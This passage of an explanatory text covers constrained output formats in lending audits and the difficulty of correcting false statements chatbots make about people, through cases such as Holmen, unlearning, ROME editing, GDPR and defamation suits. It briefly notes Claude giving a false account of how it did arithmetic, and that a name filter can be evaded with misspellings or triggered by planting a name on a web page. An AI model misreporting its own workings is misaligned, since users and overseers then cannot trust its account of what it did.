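OpenAI warns that an answer may not match the schema if the model refuses an unsafe request or reaches its length limit before finishing. Refusals appear in a separate field, so someone auditing a hiring tool, for example, can count them by group. Some providers also enforce only part of a schema. Databricks' *Structured outputs* states that its service doesn't enforce limits on the length of lists, so a lender that allowed at most four reasons for denying a loan could get six.

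Any field can contain a false value that fits the format. If an applicant has missed one payment and the model writes 3, the answer is still valid, because the format only requires a whole number. *The Constraint Tax* (2026), a study of small models, calls the concerning case "wrong answer, valid schema". Such an error can be harder to notice than broken JSON, which stops the program.

A lender could make the model choose its reasons for a refusal from a fixed list, such as "debts too high" and "too little time in job". Every notice would then contain an approved phrase, but the reason given might not be what caused the refusal. To test whether the debts caused it, the lender would still have to change the debts in the file and see whether the decision changes.

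A format can also rule out a useful answer. BoundaryML's *Structured outputs create false confidence* describes a program that reads receipts and receives a photo of an elephant. The model can reply in free text that the photo isn't a receipt, but not if the schema allows only a shop, a date and a total. The developer can add a "not a receipt" option, but has to think of it beforehand.

Constrained decoding doesn't make decisions fairer either. The models in the hiring studies had to choose one of two applicants and still favoured some groups. Limits on content are harder to enforce than limits on format, because a model can reword a blocked claim.

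### A language model that can only approve or decline

If a lender limits a language model to "approve" or "decline", an auditor can use the scorecard's error table again. Suppose the auditor gives the model the files of the same 1,000 past borrowers:

| | Repaid | Defaulted |
|---|---|---|
| Model approves | 700 | 50 |
| Model declines | 150 | 100 |

The model is wrong about 200 people, compared with 170 for the scorecard, so on this evidence the lender should keep the scorecard. The auditor could not have made that comparison with 1,000 written assessments. With the fixed format, the auditor can also calculate impact ratios without deciding which paragraphs count as approvals, and the lender can set a cutoff again by using the probability of "decline" as a score.

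Limiting the answers may also improve accuracy. Tam and colleagues found that fixed formats often helped when a model had to choose from a list. Gemini 1.5 Flash, for example, did much better in JSON mode at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses.

However, the files are still free text, so the auditor can't check every possible case, and the provider can still change the model.

Forcing a model to choose from a fixed set of answers can hide how unlikely the chosen answer was. Suppose that before blocking, the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.05, "decline" 0.04, and various requests for more information 0.91. After the software blocks those requests, the probability of "approve" rises to 0.05/0.09, or 56%. The lender's records would show an ordinary approval, although without blocking the model would very probably have requested more information. If the provider reveals probabilities,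 the lender should record how much of the total probability the software blocked, and have a person read the files where that share was large.

The limit also removes the advice that made the chatbot useful. Its output can no longer include a suggestion of a smaller loan, a question about a pay rise or a note that the file is contradictory. A third option, "refer to a loan officer", would restore some of this, but the auditor would then need a third row in the table and would have to find out what happened to the people referred. If the model referred 600 of the 1,000 borrowers, a low error rate on the other 400 wouldn't mean much.

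A lender that wants only a yes or no from three numbers has little reason to use a language model, because a scorecard is cheaper and its explanations match how it reached the decision. The language model is more useful for documents the scorecard can't use. It could read each letter in a file and fill in fields such as "confirms a pay rise: yes or no", and the scorecard could then use the new income figure. A reviewer can check such a field against the letter the same day, without waiting to see whether the borrower repays. In a sample of 500 letters, the reviewer would count how many pay rises the model missed and how many it invented.

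## Correcting a false statement about a person

A fixed format can't stop a language model from making a false statement about someone. In August 2024 Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian with no criminal record and no public role, asked ChatGPT who he was. It replied that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to kill the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The same answer correctly gave his home town, Trondheim, and the number of his sons. European law requires companies to correct false personal data, but no known method reliably corrects such data inside a language model.

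### The complaint against OpenAI

On 20 March 2025 the privacy group noyb (2025) complained to Norway's data protection authority on Holmen's behalf. It asked the authority to make OpenAI delete the answer and adjust the model to give accurate results about him. It also suggested a fine. Holmen had already complained to OpenAI himself and received a template reply.

According to the BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, OpenAI said that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved ChatGPT by adding web search. noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025) accepts that ChatGPT no longer calls Holmen a murderer. The group objects that the false data may still be in the model and that nobody can be sure of erasing it without retraining the whole model.

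Holmen had made several searches that day, including one for his brother's name, and the BBC reports that they produced different stories, all wrong. The group conceded that the earlier searches could have influenced the answer about his children.

The case has since moved to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which oversees OpenAI in the EU. In its complaint, noyb had argued against such a move, describing OpenAI's Dublin office as a small sales operation with no real power over the model. In November 2026, 20 months after the filing, noyb's case page still listed the case as pending.

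### Accuracy, rectification and erasure

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires a company to keep personal data accurate and to take "every reasonable step" to erase or correct inaccurate data without delay (Article 5). People have the right to demand a correction (Article 16). They can also demand erasure in certain cases, such as when the company had no legal basis for using the data, with exceptions that include freedom of expression (Article 17). The company normally has a month to respond to either demand.

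Holmen's complaint relies on Article 5 alone. It quotes OpenAI's warning that output may not "accurately reflect real people, places, or facts", which noyb treats as an admission that the model can't comply. That reading goes too far, because the article requires reasonable steps, not perfection. But the warning doesn't correct any false statements, so a regulator would still have to decide which corrections OpenAI could reasonably make.

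If a credit bureau's database wrongly lists a man as a convicted murderer, the bureau can find his row, correct the entry and check the change. It may also have to correct backups and tell the lenders that received the data, but each copy contains a specific entry to find.

The heise article *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* explains that a made-up claim, such as ChatGPT's story about Holmen, need not exist in the system as data that someone could change. The model wrote that Holmen "gained attention due to a tragic event", after which a death, a trial and a sentence were all likely continuations. The tendency to continue that way is spread over billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, which the model also uses to write about real murders.

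### Filtering the name

The simplest remedy is to leave the model unchanged and check its output against a list of names. In late 2024, users found that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer whenever it was about to write certain names. These included Brian Hood, an Australian mayor it had falsely described as guilty of bribery, and Jonathan Turley, a law professor it had falsely accused of sexual harassment.

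Such a filter takes little effort to add, and it works the same day. It also blocks true statements about the man, and everything about anyone else with his name. A dentist called Brian Hood couldn't get help with his own CV. Someone could stop the chatbot from summarizing a web page by putting a blocked name on it. The filter also misses misspellings and descriptions such as "the former mayor in the bribery case".

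A more careful filter would use a second model to read each answer and block only those containing a false accusation. Suppose one answer in 10,000 contains a false accusation, and the filter catches 99% of these but wrongly blocks 1% of the other answers. The table shows the results for a million answers.

| | Blocked | Let through |
|---|---|---|
| 100 bad answers | 99 | 1 |
| 999,900 good answers | 9,999 | 989,901 |

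The filter blocks about 100 good answers for every bad one. Catching every bad answer would hardly change this ratio, because good answers far outnumber bad ones. To block only one good answer per bad one, the filter could wrongly block only one in 10,000 good answers.

The company could instead apply the filter only to answers that connect a named person with a crime. If one in 100 of those answers is bad, then 10,000 of them include 100 bad and 9,900 good, and the filter blocks 99 of each. That may be acceptable, although the good answers it blocks would be accurate accounts of real crimes.

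Even 99% is optimistic for this task, because the story about Holmen reads like an accurate report of a real case. A filter that sees only the text cannot tell that it is false. It would need a reliable source to compare the answer with.

### Supplying documents with the question

Web search gives the model such a source. The software looks up the name and adds the pages it finds to the prompt, and the model answers from them. The model's weights stay the same, but it is much less likely to produce a murder story when the pages describe Holmen correctly. A company could also keep a file of corrections and add the relevant one to the prompt whenever a user asks about someone in the file.

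This remedy apparently worked for Holmen, but it doesn't always work, as two Munich publishers found in January 2026. A Google search for one publisher's name and the German word for "scam" could produce an AI Overview that began "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps and another company's dubious invoices. The city's regional court, LG München I (2026), found that none of the linked pages connected the publishers with that company. The software had the right documents but combined them wrongly. Agnoli and colleagues found a similar weakness in AI Overviews on medical questions.

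Search may also fail to help a private person, because there may be no page about them, or only pages about a namesake, and the model may then guess as before. Holmen could publish a page stating that he has never killed anyone, but that would link his name to the accusation. A company's correction file has a similar drawback, since it has to record the false claim to deny it. A developer who uses the same model through the API without search gets none of the benefit.

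The company would do better to have the chatbot reply that it has no reliable information about a private person unless a document supports the answer. Users would lose some correct answers about obscure people, but that seems a small loss compared with false claims that someone committed murder.

### Retraining to forget

The surest way to remove something a model learned is to delete the documents and train the model again from the beginning. For a leading model this is far too expensive to do for each complaint. Researchers have therefore developed cheaper methods, known as unlearning, which continue training for a short time with a different goal. A common version minimizes

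L = L_keep − α × L_forget

Each L on the right measures how improbable a set of texts is under the model. Lowering L_keep preserves the model's ability on ordinary text. Because of the minus sign, training also raises L_forget, which makes the unwanted text less probable. α sets the balance between these two goals. If it is too high, the model can lose related facts or start to write nonsense, and if it is too low, the unwanted text remains probable.

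Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, tested whether unlearning removes the targeted material from a model. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the model still retained 21% of the material on average. That figure rose to 83% when the researchers stored each weight in only 4 bits, a common way to reduce the cost of running a model.

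Unlearning that protects a model's other abilities makes only small changes to its weights, and compressing the model can erase them. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.42 to 0.44 and the software then rounds to the nearest tenth, both values become 0.4. A company could pass a test on the full model and then serve a compressed copy in which the removed information has returned.

Those tests removed text that the models had learned. Holmen's case is harder because there may be no training document that calls him a murderer. Deleting the pages that mention him could make the problem worse, because the model would have less information about him and would make up more of its answer. The company could train the model to forget the false answer itself, but that would mainly make one version of the story less likely.

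### Editing the weights

Model editing tries to change a single fact. The best-known method, ROME, which Meng, Bau and colleagues published in 2022, treats one layer of the model as a lookup table. The layer receives a list of numbers k that represents the subject, such as a person's name, and multiplies it by a matrix of weights W to get a list of numbers that influences what the model writes about that subject. To replace this result with a new one, v, the method calculates

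W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

The method uses C, a summary of the inputs that the layer usually receives, to limit the effect on other subjects. Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v, so the edit always works for that one input.

An invented example with two numbers shows what happens to other inputs. In this example, which ignores C, W is (4, 3) and the result measures how strongly an input suggests murder. A man's full name gives k = (1, 0) and a result of 4. The company wants 0, so the formula changes W to (0, 3).

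| Text the layer receives | k | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| The man's full name | (1, 0) | 4 | 0 |
| A similar name, belonging to a real murderer | (0.8, 0.6) | 5 | 1.8 |
| "The Trondheim father of three" | (0, 1) | 3 | 3 |

The edit removes the false association with the man's full name. It also weakens a true statement about someone else and has no effect when a user describes the man without naming him. Layers in real models have thousands of dimensions, so they have more room to separate subjects, but both kinds of error still occur.

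Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that model editing had an average success rate of 38.5%, compared with about 96% in earlier evaluations. The earlier tests supplied the correct previous words at every step of the answer, so one wrong word couldn't lead to others. In actual use, the model continues from its own words. The editing methods also failed badly after 1,000 edits to the same model, and a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users could receive that many complaints.

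An editor also has to supply a replacement fact. That is easy when a model gives the wrong date of birth for a celebrity, but for someone who isn't well known, the correct replacement is usually a statement that the model lacks the information.

### Checking that the statement is gone

After a credit bureau corrects a record, anyone with access can confirm the change by reading it. Checking whether a model still repeats a false accusation requires questioning it repeatedly. Suppose the accusation appears in one of every 2,000 answers to "Who is he?". A tester who asks 200 times has about a 90% chance of never seeing it (0.9995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.90). By the rule of three, the tester would need 6,000 answers without the accusation to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 2,000, and that result would apply only to that wording of the question.

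Users can ask in Norwegian, request a crime story set in Trondheim or, like Holmen, ask about a brother first. OpenAI couldn't have tested all these prompts before release, and its release tests for GPT-4o didn't cover flattery either. The tester must also decide what counts as a return of the false statement. "He has a troubled family history" makes no specific accusation, but a reader who has seen the first story will understand what it refers to.

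In the Munich case, the publishers saw one text on 20 January and a differently worded one on 26 January. Their lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February. The publishers say that a search on 10 February produced another text with similar main points. By the time of the judgment, the overview stated that the publisher should not be confused with the dubious company, so Google's system could produce a correct answer.

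James Keene, a former FBI operative whose story became the television series *Black Bird*, is suing Google in the US over a series of statements about him. According to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026), his complaint alleges that in May 2025 an AI Overview described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. Keene says he complained twice that month and received a private apology. He alleges that the claim of a life sentence reappeared in June 2026, with a prison in North Carolina added, and that later overviews called him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a "former drug-dealing kingpin". None of this has been proven. If the quotations are accurate, a filter for the original wording about three murders would have missed all the later versions.

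An auditor also can't tell from a clean set of answers whether the model still contains the false data. noyb complains that OpenAI doesn't answer requests for access to personal data, so people can't find out what the company holds. An auditor with access to the weights could run tests like the compression test, but nobody can read through the weights and confirm that a story is absent.

### Whether a model contains personal data

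Data protection authorities disagree on whether the duty to correct applies to the model itself. Hamburg's authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model doesn't store personal data, because its weights hold only statistical relations between tokens. On this view, people can demand correction or erasure of a chatbot's outputs, but can't make such demands about the model.

The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, took a different position that December, holding in Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous. Authorities must decide case by case, and a model counts as anonymous only if the chance of getting people's data out of it, whether by extraction or by ordinary questions, is insignificant. Where a company has used data unlawfully, the board said an authority could even order it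 to erase the model.

The board's test fits the technical evidence better. Models can reproduce some training text word for word, and the unlearning experiments show that information can remain in the weights even when ordinary questions no longer bring it out. But Hamburg's description is plausible for a story that the model made up while answering. Both positions treat the answer Holmen received as personal data, so in his case the dispute matters mainly for the remedy. If only outputs count as personal data, web search and a filter may be enough. But noyb maintains that a company can't just hide false information that it still processes internally.

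No European regulator had settled this in a final decision about ChatGPT. The Italian authority, the Garante, came closest in November 2024, when it fined OpenAI €15 million. Accuracy was not among the charges, which the Court of Rome's judgment (Tribunale Ordinario di Roma (2026)) lists as concerning the legal basis for training, transparency, age checks, failure to report a data breach to the authority, and failure to carry out an information campaign.

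The court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 on grounds of jurisdiction, so the judgment doesn't clear ChatGPT of the charges. In February 2024, while the case was under way, the Irish authority had recognized OpenAI's new Irish company as its European base. The court held that the Garante should then have transferred the case to Ireland. The Garante argued that it could still punish violations completed before that date, but the court found no legal basis for the distinction.

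Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) calls the fine the only final decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period, and noted in March that the Garante could still appeal. It adds that pressure from regulators had worked without fines. Within weeks of Italy's temporary ban in 2023, OpenAI had published a privacy notice, let users keep their data out of training and introduced age checks. OpenAI could add these features around the model, but correcting what the model itself produces is harder.

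### Who is liable

Courts can rule on a false statement without knowing where it is stored. On 28 May 2026 LG München I held Google directly liable for the two overviews and issued a temporary injunction that bars it from repeating eight listed claims about the main publisher in the form shown in the judgment. Each violation can bring a fine of up to €250,000.

Google argued that the overview only summarized other people's pages and that users could check the links. The court answered that the overview had its own wording, structure and conclusions, and that users' ability to disprove a statement doesn't excuse whoever made it. If Google weren't liable, the publishers would have nobody to sue, since none of the linked sites had made the claim. The court also thought Google could have compared the overview with its sources. It didn't decide whether a company must do so before anyone complains,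 because these publishers had complained.

The injunction covers reworded claims better than a filter does, because it lists claims by their meaning and a judge can decide whether a new sentence makes the same claim. But a judge decides this after publication, one case at a time, and Google still has to find a technical way to comply. Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026) points out that Google could remove AI Overviews in Germany, whereas a chatbot company would have no product without generated answers. Google announced an appeal in June.

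US plaintiffs have a harder task. In May 2025 a court in Georgia ruled for OpenAI against Mark Walters, a radio host whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of embezzlement. The journalist who received the answer hadn't believed it, and the court gave weight to OpenAI's warnings about errors. Google cites a similar warning in its defence against Keene, but in September 2026 the judge let part of the case continue, partly because the two sides dispute whether the warning appeared. The German court required no proof of fault, but Bot Mutiny reports that Keene must prove "actual malice", meaning that Google knew the statements were false or recklessly disregarded whether they were.

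Complaints are important evidence because the plaintiff must prove malice. A company that has received a detailed complaint can't easily say it didn't know an answer was false, and Keene's case rests largely on what Google did after he complained. But a company that knows an answer is false may still be unable to prevent the next version of it, so a court may have to decide whether the company was reckless to keep the service running.

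In July 2026 a Delaware judge also refused to dismiss a suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who says that Google's chatbot Bard spread false accusations of sexual assault against him. The judge made no finding of liability. According to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026), Starbuck also claims that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, and says he learned this from the chatbot. The judge wouldn't rule out at this early stage that the software "can review and understand its own programming". Claude's false account of how it added 36 and 59 is a good reason to give little weight to a chatbot's statements about how it works.
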